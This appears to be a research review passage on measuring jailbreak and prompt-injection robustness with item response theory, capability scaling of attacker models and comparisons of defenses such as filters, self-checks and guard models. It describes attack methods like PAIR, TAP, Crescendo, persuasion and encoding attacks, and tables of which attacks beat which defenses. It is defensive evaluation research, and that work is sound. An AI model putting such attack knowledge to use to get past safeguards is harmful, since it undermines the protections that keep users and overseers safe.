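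A larger study also found that slopes, or discrimination estimates, were unstable. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave eight safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test prompts, to as many as 192 language models. They split the models in half at random, picked the 25 prompts with the highest discrimination in one half, and re-estimated the discrimination of those prompts in the other. On average, the prompts kept only 28% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench. When the estimates used priors, the prompts kept 68% and 76%.

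Tables of attacks are smaller still. Xu and colleagues had 13 attack methods, and Fang and colleagues had 30. Trying each method on hundreds of requests makes every success rate more precise, but a defense's slope is still estimated from only 13 or 30 attackers, and one method that happens to work unusually well against that defense can change the slope. With so few methods, directly comparing attack success rates is a safer way to show that two defenses cross than comparing fitted slopes.

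### Language models as respondents

Most published work on safety uses the reverse arrangement, in which language models are the respondents, prompts are the items, and a safe answer counts as correct. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on testing AI systems by attacking them, calls the model's ability "adversarial robustness" and the prompt's difficulty "attack strength".

In the Rasch model, the reversal only changes signs. If the logit of a successful attack is skill minus difficulty, the logit of successful resistance is difficulty minus skill. The 2PL model changes more, because the discrimination now belongs to the prompt:

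logit P(d resists a) = α(a) × [δ(d) − θ(a)].

Here δ(d) is the target's robustness and θ(a) is the prompt's strength. Because α(a) is positive, a more robust target is more likely to resist any given prompt. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* that, on ordinary benchmarks, the 2PL model likewise ranks respondents in the same order on every item, however much the slopes vary.

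The 2PL model lets the difficulty order of items vary between respondents, but it assumes that every item ranks the respondents in the same order. If attackers are the respondents and defenses are the items, the order of defenses can depend on the attacker, but every defense must rank the attackers the same way. If defended models are the respondents and prompts are the items, only the order of prompts can vary. A 2PL analysis of a safety benchmark therefore assumes that every prompt ranks the models in the same order, so its robustness estimates can't be used as evidence that this is true. Such evidence could come only from testing how well the assumption fits the responses.

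A prompt is also narrower than an attacker. It combines a particular harmful request with whatever technique its writer used, so either may be what makes the prompt strong.

### RedTeam Arena

In 2024 LMSYS, the research group that started the model-comparison site Chatbot Arena, applied these ideas to a public game. In LMSYS's *RedTeam Arena*, players tried to persuade language models to say forbidden words, and thousands of people took part. The leaderboard rated players, models and target words together. It treated each round as a match between a player on one side and a model with a target word on the other, using a formula that LMSYS called Extended Elo:

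P(player wins) = e^(player) / [e^(player) + e^(model + word)].

In logits, this is the player's rating minus the model's rating minus the word's rating. Without the word's rating, it is the usual Elo formula.

Rating models and words separately takes much less data than rating every combination. With 20 models and 50 words, there are 1,000 combinations but only 70 separate ratings to estimate, plus the players' ratings. Separate ratings also let LMSYS distinguish a model's resistance from a word's difficulty.

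The saving depends on the assumption that the ratings are additive. If one word is one logit harder than another to get out of one model, it must be one logit harder to get out of every model, and a player's skill must count equally against every model. The formula therefore ranks the models in the same order of difficulty for every player and every word. A model trained by its developer to avoid one word would violate the assumption, and so would a player with a trick that worked on only one family of models. LMSYS announced the method without reporting a test for either case.

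*Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil) describes two ways to fit such ratings. Batch fitting uses all the matches at once and converges to one set of ratings. Online fitting, which RedTeam Arena used, updates the ratings after each match and never converges, which helps if players improve or models change. The ratings of a model and a player may then drift for reasons unrelated to a crossing.

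### Adaptive testing of safety benchmarks

If one scale does hold, it can make testing much cheaper. A prompt that nearly every model handles safely reveals little about which of two good models is safer. In the 2PL model, the information a prompt gives about a model is

α² × P × (1 − P),

where P is the model's chance of a safe answer. A prompt that a model handles safely half the time is about five times as informative as one with the same slope that it handles safely 95% of the time. Doubling the slope at the same P quadruples the information.

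Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, used this formula to choose prompts from six safety benchmarks. They repeatedly set aside ten random language models and estimated each prompt's difficulty and discrimination from the remaining 19 to 72 models, depending on the benchmark. They then tested each of the ten models one prompt at a time, choosing the most informative prompt for its current estimated ability and updating the estimate after every answer. They compared the resulting ranking of the ten models with their ranking on the full benchmark using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical.

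| Benchmark | Prompts in full | Prompts needed for a correlation of 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | more than 3,000 |

The method used 80% to 99.9% fewer prompts on the five benchmarks where it reached 0.90. Some of that reduction comes from redundancy in the benchmarks rather than from how the method selects prompts. On HarmBench, randomly selected prompts did as well as adaptively selected ones, and on SafetyBench about 556 randomly selected prompts were enough.

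The estimates also separate models with nearly perfect scores. On Anthropic Red Team, 67 of the 77 models gave safe answers more than 95% of the time, but their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. A score of 95.7% on that benchmark means 43 unsafe answers and 99.9% means one, so a gap of several logits at the top can come from a few dozen prompts.

These results show that a few prompts can reproduce a benchmark's overall ranking, but that ranking averages over all the prompts, so different kinds of attack might still produce different rankings. Adaptive testing relies more heavily on a common order than ordinary testing does, because two models may receive almost entirely different prompts. Comparing them is then fair only if the model with the better estimate would also have done better on the other model's prompts. Spagliardi and colleagues acknowledge that a model may withstand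 direct harmful requests and still be vulnerable to prompt injection.

### Testing the fit

The most direct check is to hide some results, fit the model to the rest and predict the hidden ones. Hiding a whole cell tests whether skill and difficulty are enough to predict an untried pairing, whereas hiding a few requests from every cell mostly tests whether a success rate stays the same from one request to the next. If one hides the persistent attacker's result against the filter in the invented table, the Rasch model predicts a success rate of about 6% from the other eight cells, while the actual rate is 60%.

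Fonseca Rivera and colleagues held out whole language models instead of individual cells, and found that two or more latent dimensions predicted the held-out models' responses clearly better than one did.

A likelihood-ratio test compares the Rasch model with the 2PL model by fitting both and doubling the difference between their log-likelihoods. If the slopes were equal, the result would usually be close to the number of extra slopes in the 2PL model, so a much larger value is evidence against equal slopes. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues rejected equal slopes on all eight of their benchmarks, with p-values below 10⁻¹⁰⁹.

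The Akaike information criterion favoured unequal slopes on all eight benchmarks, while the Bayesian information criterion favoured equal slopes on seven. Both criteria penalise extra parameters. With about 170 language models, each extra slope adds a penalty of roughly 5 points under the Bayesian criterion and 2 under the Akaike criterion, and the unequal-slopes model needs hundreds of slopes per benchmark. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues attribute the conflicting results to this penalty, since the fitted slopes differed by about a factor of ten within each benchmark.

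Even if the slopes do differ, they belong to prompts, so they show only that which of two prompts is harder to resist can depend on the model. The 2PL model assumes that the robustness ranking of the models is the same for every prompt. To test for crossings between defenses this way, researchers would have to fit a slope to each defense, with attackers as respondents, and then check whether any crossing falls within the range of the attackers' skills.

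Residuals, the differences between observed and predicted success rates, show where a model goes wrong. Fitted to all nine cells of the invented table, the Rasch model predicts that the persistent attacker will succeed about 33% of the time against the filter and 37% against the self-check. The table's rates are 60% and 15%. With 100 requests per cell, these are about 5.7 standard errors above and 4.6 below the predictions, far more than chance would produce.

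Averaging the residuals over all attackers would hide this. A Rasch model fitted by maximum likelihood matches each defense's total number of successes, so the average residual for every defense is zero. Spagliardi and colleagues similarly compared, for each prompt, the observed share of models that answered safely with the share their 2PL model predicted. The typical error was at most four percentage points. But, as they note, they had fitted the model to the same responses. Averages can also agree closely even when the errors for particular models are large.

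A better check averages the residuals separately for each kind of attacker, such as people, programs and language models. If people beat the filter more often than predicted and programs less often, the filter's difficulty depends on who is attacking. Psychologists call this differential item functioning. Person-fit statistics check attackers one at a time and flag those who fail easy items but pass hard ones, as a specialist would. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used a person-fit statistic to look for language models that behaved more cautiously than usual on only some prompts. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary models, it caught at least 80% of these cases.

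Overall measures of fit can miss a ranking reversal that matters to a developer. For example, a model of 30 attackers and 10 defenses might predict 288 of the 300 success rates perfectly and miss the other 12 by 15 percentage points each. If those 12 belong to six attackers who reverse the order of the two hardest defenses, the root-mean-square error for the whole table is only 3 points, but the model ranks those two defenses in the wrong order for a fifth of the attackers.

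Luo and colleagues found reversals of this kind among language models with nearly equal scores on a reasoning benchmark. Two 70-billion-parameter models differed by only seven correct answers out of 5,761, but one was better at ordering adjectives and the other at a type of logical deduction. To find such patterns, they added an interaction to the Rasch model. Every language model and every question gets a position on a map, and the chance of a correct answer falls as the distance between them grows. On a similar map of attacks, an attacker would be close to the defenses its methods work especially well against, and two equally skilled attackers could be far apart.

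## How well attacker and target capability predict success

Item response theory estimates an attacker's skill from the same results it then tries to explain. It is harder to measure skill and difficulty separately, before any attack, and use those measurements to predict which attackers will succeed against which targets. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, with language models as both attackers and targets. They measured each model's capability by its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark covering subjects from physics to law. Their results are the strongest evidence for a single scale, because scores on a benchmark that involves no attacks predicted a good deal about how the attacks turned out.

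### More than 600 pairs of models

The attackers were 22 models that anyone can download and modify, the largest more than a hundred times the size of the smallest. Safety-trained models often refuse to help attack another model, so Panfilov and colleagues first removed this reluctance with further training. This changed each model's MMLU-Pro score by at most about four percentage points. The 29 targets included the same models with their safety training intact and closed models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3.

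The study used four attack methods, and in each one the attacking model writes requests in ordinary language. PAIR revises its prompt after each reply. TAP does the same but pursues several versions at once and drops the weakest. Crescendo builds up to the harmful request over several messages, and PAP uses a list of persuasion techniques without learning from refusals. Each method had 24 or 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests from HarmBench, and a request counted as a success if any attempt worked. For each pair of attacker and target, the researchers kept only the result of the most successful method.

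An attacker's average success rate across the targets rose almost linearly with its MMLU-Pro score (rank correlation above 0.84). For each target, the researchers used the highest success rate any attacker reached, since one strong attacker is enough to break a system. This rate fell gradually as the target's MMLU-Pro score approached the strongest attacker's score of about 62%, and steeply above it. The fitted curve accounted for 83% of the variation between targets (R² = 0.83), but only after the researchers excluded four unusually resistant ones.

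### The capability gap

Averages and maximums can look this orderly even when individual attackers disagree about which target is harder. Panfilov and colleagues also fitted a separate curve for each target t, using all the attackers that had faced it:

gap(a, t) = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score),

logit P(a, t) = k(t) × gap(a, t) + b(t).

The slope k(t) sets how quickly attack success rises as the attacker becomes more capable relative to the target, and the intercept b(t) sets the success rate when the two are equally capable. For example, an attacker that scores 50% on MMLU-Pro has a capability gap of about −1 to a target that scores 73%.

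For their forecasts, the researchers used a median curve with a slope of 1.73 and an intercept of −0.79.

| Capability gap | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| −1 | 7% |
| 0 | 31% |
| 1 | 72% |

An attacker usually fails when it is one logit less capable than its target and usually succeeds when it is one logit more capable. The curve for the Qwen2.5 family was also close to the results for Gemini and OpenAI models that were not used to fit it.

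If every target had the same slope, this would be the Rasch model with capability in place of estimated skill, and the order of difficulty would be the same for all attackers. The targets could still have different intercepts, because a lower intercept makes a target harder for every attacker.

### How often the fitted curves cross

In the fits that Panfilov and colleagues published for 27 targets, the slopes range from 0.92 for o3-mini to 2.31 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, so some of the curves must cross. A graph of success against the capability gap doesn't show where they cross, because the same attacker has a different gap to each target. Comparing two targets for one attacker requires converting the gaps back to the attacker's own score.

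For example, these are the success rates that the published fits imply for Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and the more capable Qwen2.5-32B:

| Attacker's MMLU-Pro score | Success against Vicuna-7B | Success against Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 32% |
| 37% | 77% | 77% |
| 60% | 93% | 97% |

Qwen is harder than Vicuna for weak attackers to break but easier for strong ones. This reversal is not very convincing, because the difference of four percentage points among strong attackers is two requests out of 50.

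The same calculation can be applied to all 22 open models among the targets, which form 231 pairs. About 30 of these pairs (13%) change order between the weakest attacker's score (15%) and the strongest's (62%). If the rankings were random, about half would. No target moves more than six places. Qwen2.5-72B, for instance, goes from tenth hardest for the weakest attacker to sixteenth for the strongest. The six hardest targets are the same for both attackers, and only the top two swap places.

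This looks like a single scale with modest deviations, but the count of 30 crossings could be too high or too low. Each slope comes from about 23 points, so some of the crossings are probably noise. The count may also miss others, because a straight line cannot show one attacker doing unexpectedly well against one target. The average R² of the separate fits was 0.64 in logits, which leaves about a third of the variation within each target unexplained. Some of that may be sampling error, and some may be interactions between attacker and target that would disturb a common ranking.

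### Targets that capability does not explain

The intercepts vary much more than the slopes. Against an equally capable attacker, the fits predict a success rate of about 1.6% for Llama-2-7B and 95% for Qwen2.5-32B. The three Llama 2 models and Llama-3-8B, which the researchers left out of the earlier curve, resist attack far better than their benchmark scores predict. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that this is partly because Llama 2 tends to refuse even harmless requests, and that Llama-3-8B's developers may have trained it on attacks. Later Llama models are closer to the general trend.

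These exceptions make it harder to predict a target's difficulty from its capability, but they are much less of a problem for a consistent ranking, because all four models are harder than the other 18 open targets for every attacker in the study, according to the fits. Safety training seems to have made the four much harder to attack without changing which attackers do best.

### What the best of four attacks hides

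Panfilov and colleagues kept only the most successful method for each attacker-target pair, which removed most of the evidence about whether the methods agree. Suppose an attacking model beats target A on 60% of requests with PAIR and 20% with PAP, but beats target B on 20% with PAIR and 60% with PAP. The two methods rank the targets in opposite orders, yet the best result is 60% against both. The best result is the right figure for a developer who expects attackers to try everything, but it doesn't show whether different methods would rank the targets the same way.

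In the separate results, PAIR and TAP did better overall, but PAP and Crescendo did relatively better on the more robust targets. The best method therefore depends on the target, but the methods may still rank the targets in the same order. For example, PAP could beat TAP on a robust target and lose to it on a weak one, while both succeed less often on the robust target.

To save money, the researchers did not run PAP or Crescendo against the closed models, so the most capable targets faced fewer methods. The two missing methods were the ones that did relatively well against robust targets. Including them might have raised the best success rates for the closed models and could not have lowered them, so success may fall less steeply against highly capable targets than the curve shows.

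All four methods also depend on a language model writing persuasive or misleading text, which a more capable model can probably do better. None uses the target's internals to compute changes to a prompt or plants instructions in a document. The researchers repeated the PAIR attacks with requests from another collection, ClearHarm. Success rates were higher and still rose with the attacker's capability, with a correlation of 0.62 compared with 0.67 on HarmBench. This suggests that the trend doesn't depend on one set of requests, but it doesn't test a different kind of attack.

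### Attackers that are better or worse than their scores

Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, had four reasoning models converse with nine target models to try to get answers to 70 harmful requests. DeepSeek-R1 got an answer with the highest harm grade from at least one target on 90% of the requests, while Qwen3 235B did so on only 12.9%. Qwen3 often told the target what strategy it was using, and sometimes it dropped its attacker role and steered the conversation towards safety. The attackers still had their safety training, so this isn't a direct test of the capability curve, but it shows that a large general-purpose model can be a poor attacker for reasons that a knowledge benchmark would not measure.

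Panfilov and colleagues warned that their curve might fail if someone trained a weak model specifically to attack. Several groups have now done this. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* reports that such training made Qwen3-8B a more effective attacker, including on harmful goals it had not practised. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained attackers of 7 to 14 billion parameters, some of them against the much stronger GPT-4.1. They found that removing a model's safety training does not automatically make it a good attacker, but that their training did. The attacks also worked on models that the attackers had not encountered in training, but those models were all small, so the result is only weak evidence about whether the attacks would transfer to stronger targets.

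The clearest comparison is in *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), for which OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 to plant malicious instructions in material that other models read. On test scenarios from a public competition, the resulting model, GPT-Red, succeeded far more often against GPT-5.1 than ordinary GPT-5.5 did, even when both could test their attacks on the target first. On ten other tasks, the two attackers made similar progress on the easy ones, but only GPT-Red kept making progress on the hard ones. A difference in general capability is unlikely to explain these results, because GPT-Red began as GPT-5.5 and its training also included ordinary tasks to preserve its other abilities.

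MMLU-Pro is a poor measure of skill for trained attackers, but attack difficulty could still fit a single scale. Training that makes an attacker more successful against every target just moves it up the scale, while training that helps mainly against certain targets may change which targets are harder to attack.

Wallace and colleagues found signs both for and against a single ranking. When attacker and defender trained together, later versions of the attacker were almost always better against every version of the defender. Attackers that trained against a fixed defender got better at beating that defender but did worse against others. In another experiment, an early version of GPT-Red trained against nine defenders, and the attacks it found for one did not always work on the other eight. The attacker might still have beaten all nine by writing a new attack for each.

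An attacker's training can also bias a comparison between targets. The security company Gray Swan uses a trained attacker called Shade to test how well models resist planted instructions. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) advises caution in comparing models' results because Shade was trained against Claude models. Shade may have learned weaknesses specific to Claude, so a leaderboard based on its attacks could make Claude look less robust than a leaderboard based on another attacker would.

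### Newer targets

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared the capability of 13 newer models with the results of the competition from which OpenAI took its scenarios. Attackers succeeded somewhat less often against models with higher scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, but the correlation was only −0.31 and not statistically significant. With 13 models, the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.7 to 0.3, so the data fit anything from a fairly strong relationship to none.

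Within the Claude family, the more capable models were harder to attack, with success rates per attempt of 1.3% for Haiku 4.5, 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.5. Across families, capability predicted success much less well. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on GPQA Diamond, but attackers succeeded on 8.5% of attempts against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its capability. This is consistent with the widely varying intercepts in the capability curves, although those curves are based on a different kind of attack from planted instructions.

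Robustness may still form something like a scale even if capability doesn't determine it. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks against other models, the 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker targets, never beat Opus. On a perfect Guttman scale, the attacks that beat Opus would have worked on every easier target, so the results show a clear common order with many exceptions.

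### The forecast for human red-teaming

Panfilov and colleagues used their median curve to forecast how often human red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, will succeed. They treated a human red-teamer as an attacker with an MMLU-Pro score of 89.8%. The predicted success rate is 31% against an equally capable model, 11% against a model that scores 95%, and less than 1% against one that scores 99%.

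The direction of this forecast is more certain than its numbers. For the 23 targets left after excluding the four early Llama models, the published table of fits has a median slope of 1.45 and a median intercept of 1.23. These values would give the human red-teamer a 53% success rate against the model that scores 95%, instead of the forecast's 11%. The table leaves out TAP and PAP, but this cannot easily explain the difference, because adding methods to a best-of-several result should raise success rates. Success falls as targets improve under either curve, but the date at which human red-teaming stops being useful could be very different.

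A multiple-choice score is also a doubtful measure of a person's skill at attacking. People apply what they learn from one request to the next and invent methods that none of the four attacks includes. The forecast assumes that attack methods stay about as good as they were in 2025, while a red-teamer of fixed ability faces increasingly capable targets.

Later results from OpenAI fit the prediction that more capable targets are harder to attack. Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-Red's success rate fell with each new model from GPT-5.3 onwards, to below 4% for GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 also resisted all the human-written attacks they replayed from the competition, but people had written those attacks for older models and had no chance to adapt them to GPT-5.6. OpenAI had also trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red, and earlier models on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors, so that training may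 explain more of the improvement than greater general capability does.

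## Cases where the order of defenses changes with the attack

Panfilov and colleagues kept only the best attack's results, but several other studies report each attack's results separately. Some of the reversals in the order of defenses in these studies are much too large to be noise.

### A filter and a self-check with different weaknesses

*Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most controlled comparison. It tests two published defenses separately on the same model, Llama-3.1-8B, using the same 100 harmful requests. SAGE tells the model to assess each request before answering it, all in a single reply. Llama Guard 3 is a filter that classifies each request and blocks it if it seems harmful. Each attack had 100 tries per request, and a request counted as broken if any try succeeded.

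The attacks differed in whether they changed the request's encoding and whether they changed the prompt between tries.

| Attack | Requests broken, self-check | Requests broken, filter |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request, same prompt every time | 7 | 5 |
| New surface form on every try | 3 | 16 |
| Different encoding, same prompt every time | 67 | 13 |
| Different encoding, new wording on every try | 74 | 57 |

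An attacker who varies the surface form succeeds less often against the self-check (3%) than against the filter (16%), while one who changes the encoding and keeps the prompt fixed succeeds much more often against the self-check (67%) than against the filter (13%). Facing the self-check instead of the filter cuts the surface attack's odds of success to about a sixth (−1.8 logits) and multiplies the encoding attack's by almost 14 (2.6 logits). These two effects differ by about 4.4 logits, which is more than the 2.9 between the beginner and the persistent attacker in the invented table.

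The two gaps are unlikely to be due to chance, since with 100 requests they are roughly three and nine standard errors. Zhang and colleagues also found a mistake in their encoding attack midway through the project, and when they reran the corrected version against the self-check, it broke 61 and 59 requests instead of 67. A more serious qualification is that many of the successes were mild, and only 24 of the 67 included specific, usable information. That is still more than the 13 requests the same attack broke at any level of severity under the filter, although the 95% interval for the 24 is 13 to 28.

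Zhang and colleagues conclude that the two defenses are vulnerable to different factors. Under the self-check, changing the encoding while keeping the prompt fixed raised the number of requests on which the attack succeeded from 7 to 67. Varying the wording as well raised it only to 74, a difference that could be due to chance. Under the filter, varying the wording of encoded requests raised the number from 13 to 57, while encoding requests with varied wording raised it only from 52 to 57.

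They attribute this to how each defense reaches its verdict. The filter always gives the same verdict on the same text, so an attacker gets another chance to pass it only by changing the prompt. The self-check depends on how well the target handles the form of the request, and Llama often failed to turn its own assessment of an encoded request into a refusal.

The same study found a related reversal in the order of the attacks, with the encoding attack doing better against the self-check and the surface attack doing better at getting past filters. One filter let through at least one surface version of 93 of the 100 requests and the encoded version of 60, whichever model it protected. But the target still has to produce a harmful answer, and it did so less often for the surface attack. When Zhang and colleagues counted harmful answers for three targets and two filter systems, the surface attack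 was ahead in only four of the six combinations. They therefore reject the broad claim that filters reverse the order of attacks in deployed systems.

This caveat concerns the order of the attacks, so the two defenses still switch order on Llama. They may not do so on other target models. In a separate round of tests, the encoding attack succeeded on 59 requests on Llama under the self-check (SAGE) and 9 under the filter, but on Gemma-2-9B it succeeded on 12 and 10, nearly a tie. The target also affected how SAGE ranked against SelfDefend, which asks a separate model whether the request is harmful. Against the same attack, SAGE was weaker than SelfDefend on Llama (59 successful requests against 21) but stronger on Gemma (12 against 21).

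### Robust models with one bad weakness

Larger studies have compared whole models, each with its own refusal training as the defense. Fang and colleagues tested 30 attacks on 10 models. Success rates against GPT-5.1 ranged from 0% for six of the attacks to 94% for another. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, looks much more robust, with an average success rate of about 9% and 15 attacks that never worked. But an attack that hides the request in a puzzle succeeded against it 82% of the time, and one that embeds the request in a longer scenario succeeded 51% of the time.

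Whether GPT-5.1 or GPT-OSS-120B is easier to break depends on the attack. The attack that succeeded 94% of the time on GPT-5.1 never succeeded on GPT-OSS-120B. Another attack reached 82% on GPT-OSS-120B but can't have scored above about 71% on GPT-5.1, because it is one of the three candidate-generating attacks that average about 23.5% there. GPT-OSS-120B is therefore easier to break with that attack, even though attacks on it succeed 9% of the time on average, compared with about 30% for GPT-5.1.

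The same data contain a lot of agreement. Almost any attacker would find GPT-OSS-120B more robust than GPT-3.5-Turbo. The 30 attacks had an average success rate of 79% on GPT-3.5-Turbo, and none fell below 50%. On GPT-OSS-120B, 25 of them had success rates below 20%, at least 30 percentage points lower than on GPT-3.5-Turbo. Even the attack that reached 82% on GPT-OSS-120B reached 100% on GPT-3.5-Turbo.

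Fang and colleagues had AI agents rebuild the attacks from published papers. The rebuilt attacks closely matched the original success rates on average, but individual attacks scored as much as 16 points lower or 20 points higher. Each attack also kept its own budget. This makes comparisons between attacks risky, but matters less when comparing two models under the same attack.

Whether a model counts as weak against every attack depends on which attacks are tested. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* reports results for 19 attacks on six models. A fixed persona template succeeded on all 100 requests with Vicuna but on only 2 of 100 with GPT-3.5. Vicuna comes closer to being weak against every attack, since each of the 19 succeeded on it for at least 70 requests.

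In CASCADE's table, the order of Llama 2 and Claude Sonnet 4 also changes with the attack. Two attacks use strings that a program computed on other models. The first succeeded on 2 requests against Llama 2 and 44 against Claude, while the second succeeded on 97 against Llama 2 and 2 against Claude. Three of the second attack's five strings were actually computed on Llama 2 itself, which makes its result less surprising. But the order still reverses without that attack, because translating the requests into other languages succeeded on 71 against Llama 2 and none against Claude.

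GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 are a better example of a ranking with an exception. Claude was harder to break for 14 of the 19 attacks and tied for three. It was easier to break for the other two, by one request in one case and 35 in the other, so a leaderboard that put Claude first would be right for most attacks in this study but badly wrong for the one with the 35-request gap.

### One order overall, another for some requests

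The order of two models under a single attack can also change with the kind of request. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested three Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models judged the answer harmful. All three models faced TAP, a branching search, and PAP, a persuasion method, both of which Panfilov and colleagues also used.

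| Requests and attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requests, TAP | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| All requests, PAP | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Cybersecurity, TAP | 11.4% | 0.6% | 1.1% |
| Cybersecurity, PAP | 7.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Ethical and social, TAP | 8.0% | 8.2% | 13.9% |
| Ethical and social, PAP | 2.9% | 0.6% | 11.3% |

Over all requests, Fable 5 was the hardest to break under both attacks, followed by Opus 4.8 and then Fable 5.1. The last two are practically tied under TAP, with a difference of 18 successes out of 7,826 attempts. Two other groups of attacks, which Franco ran only on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, also succeeded less often on Fable 5, so the ranking looks consistent so far.

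The ranking is less consistent within the categories. Someone who wants malware would find Opus 4.8 much easier to break than Fable 5.1, but someone who wants hate speech or harassment (both in the ethical and social category) would find Fable 5.1 easier. This holds for both attacks, so two attackers with the same method and skill could rank the models in opposite orders only because they want different content.

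In the ethical and social category, the order of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 also changes with the attack. PAIR, which revises one prompt after each refusal, succeeded on 6.4% of about 1,000 requests against Opus 4.8 and 9.2% against Fable 5. PAP succeeded on 2.9% against Opus 4.8 and 0.6% against Fable 5. Franco ran PAIR on only some of the requests. PAIR's overall rates, 7.7% against Opus 4.8 and 4.7% against Fable 5, don't show this reversal, largely because Opus 4.8 does much worse on cybersecurity.

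Part of Fable 5's lead comes from empty responses, which it returned to about 44% of the TAP and PAP attempts, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. Among the attempts that got an answer, TAP succeeded about equally often against both models (10.1% for Opus 4.8 and 9.7% for Fable 5), but PAP still succeeded over four times as often against Opus 4.8 (3.1% compared with 0.7%).

The comparisons with Fable 5.1 are less certain than the one between the other two models. Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months later and used a newer attacking model, which may have raised the success rates of attacks on Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 and Opus 4.8 also swap places in the overall ranking if one or two of the five judges are enough to confirm a success.

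### Which defense wins against which attack

Most comparisons of defenses report which one came out best. *AlcaTRAz* (Reš, Kaška and colleagues, 2026) tested four defenses on 33 open models with 22 kinds of attack. The paper's own defense, also called AlcaTRAz, inserts punctuation at particular places in the user's prompt to disrupt the attack, and it was best in 73.4% of the combinations of model and attack. RA-LLM, which randomly deletes parts of the prompt, was best in 23.5%, an added instruction to put safety before helpfulness in 3.0%, and Llama Guard in 0.1%.

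AlcaTRAz performed best on most models for 18 of the 22 attacks. RA-LLM did so for the other four, though Reš and colleagues report that AlcaTRAz was only narrowly behind. This suggests that the best defense is fairly consistent but changes with a few attacks.

The winner here is the defense with the highest score, not necessarily the one with the lowest attack success rate. The score adds the fall in the harmfulness of answers to attacks and the change in the usefulness of answers to ordinary questions, each on a scale from 0 to 10. Llama Guard's answers to attacks were the least harmful by a wide margin, averaging 1.3 compared with 4.5 for AlcaTRAz. It lost because it blocked most ordinary questions, at least as Reš and colleagues had set it up. AlcaTRAz and RA-LLM reduced usefulness by nearly the same amount, 0.27 and 0.34 points on average, so RA-LLM's wins probably reflect less harmful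 answers.

The winning defense, AlcaTRAz, also had advantages in the tests by Reš and colleagues, who made it. They developed its rules on the same 22 kinds of attack they later tested it against, though with different requests, and used the same judge in development and testing. None of the attackers adapted to the defense. RA-LLM might win more often against attacks that AlcaTRAz was not developed to stop.

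### The order of attacks before and after a defense

Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation*, tested whether adding a defense changes the ranking of attacks. They ranked nine attacks on three open models, with and without their defense. The defense estimates how often each possible first word of an answer leads to a harmful continuation and makes the dangerous first words less likely. It is only a diagnostic tool, because fully measuring a single prompt can take 10,000 generated answers.

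The rankings of attacks with and without the defense were similar but far from identical. The average rank correlation was between 0.585 and 0.791, depending on the model, and an attack moved by 0.79 to 1.52 places on average. In 13% to 30% of comparisons, the strongest attack without the defense was no longer among the strongest with it. On Gemma 3, choosing the strongest attack for each request without the defense gave a 97% chance of a harmful answer without the defense and 57% with it. Choosing attacks for their strength against the defense gave a 91% chance without it and 87% with it.

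These correlations come from ranking the attacks separately for each request, which overstates how much the average ranking changes. Averaged over all 100 requests on Gemma 4, the three strongest attacks had success rates of about 63%, 58% and 34% before the defense and 40%, 35% and 17% after it, so their order stayed the same. An attacker who can choose a different attack for each request gains a lot from knowing the defense, but someone comparing average success rates would see much less change in the ranking.

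Zhou and Wang compared one defense with no defense, so their results are little evidence of whether two defenses would switch order under a different attack. The results do show that the order of attacks can be fairly stable overall and still be wrong for many individual requests.

### Close and distant defenses

CASCADE has the most useful data on how often defenses change rank, because it tests 12 defenses against the same five attacks. Like PandaGuard, one of the earlier comparisons it cites, CASCADE found no defense that was best against every attack. The table below shows how many of 100 requests each attack succeeded on against Vicuna. Four of the defenses only add text to the prompt, such as a safety reminder, sample refusals or a protective suffix.

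| Defense | Computed text A | Computed text B | Style instruction | Disguised task | Model-written | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard on requests | 0 | 3 | 2 | 23 | 60 | 18 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard on requests | 18 | 18 | 17 | 26 | 62 | 28 |
| WildGuard on answers | 24 | 14 | 9 | 65 | 38 | 30 |
| Llama Guard 3 on answers | 6 | 13 | 4 | 97 | 39 | 32 |
| GuardReasoner on answers | 12 | 14 | 6 | 90 | 42 | 33 |
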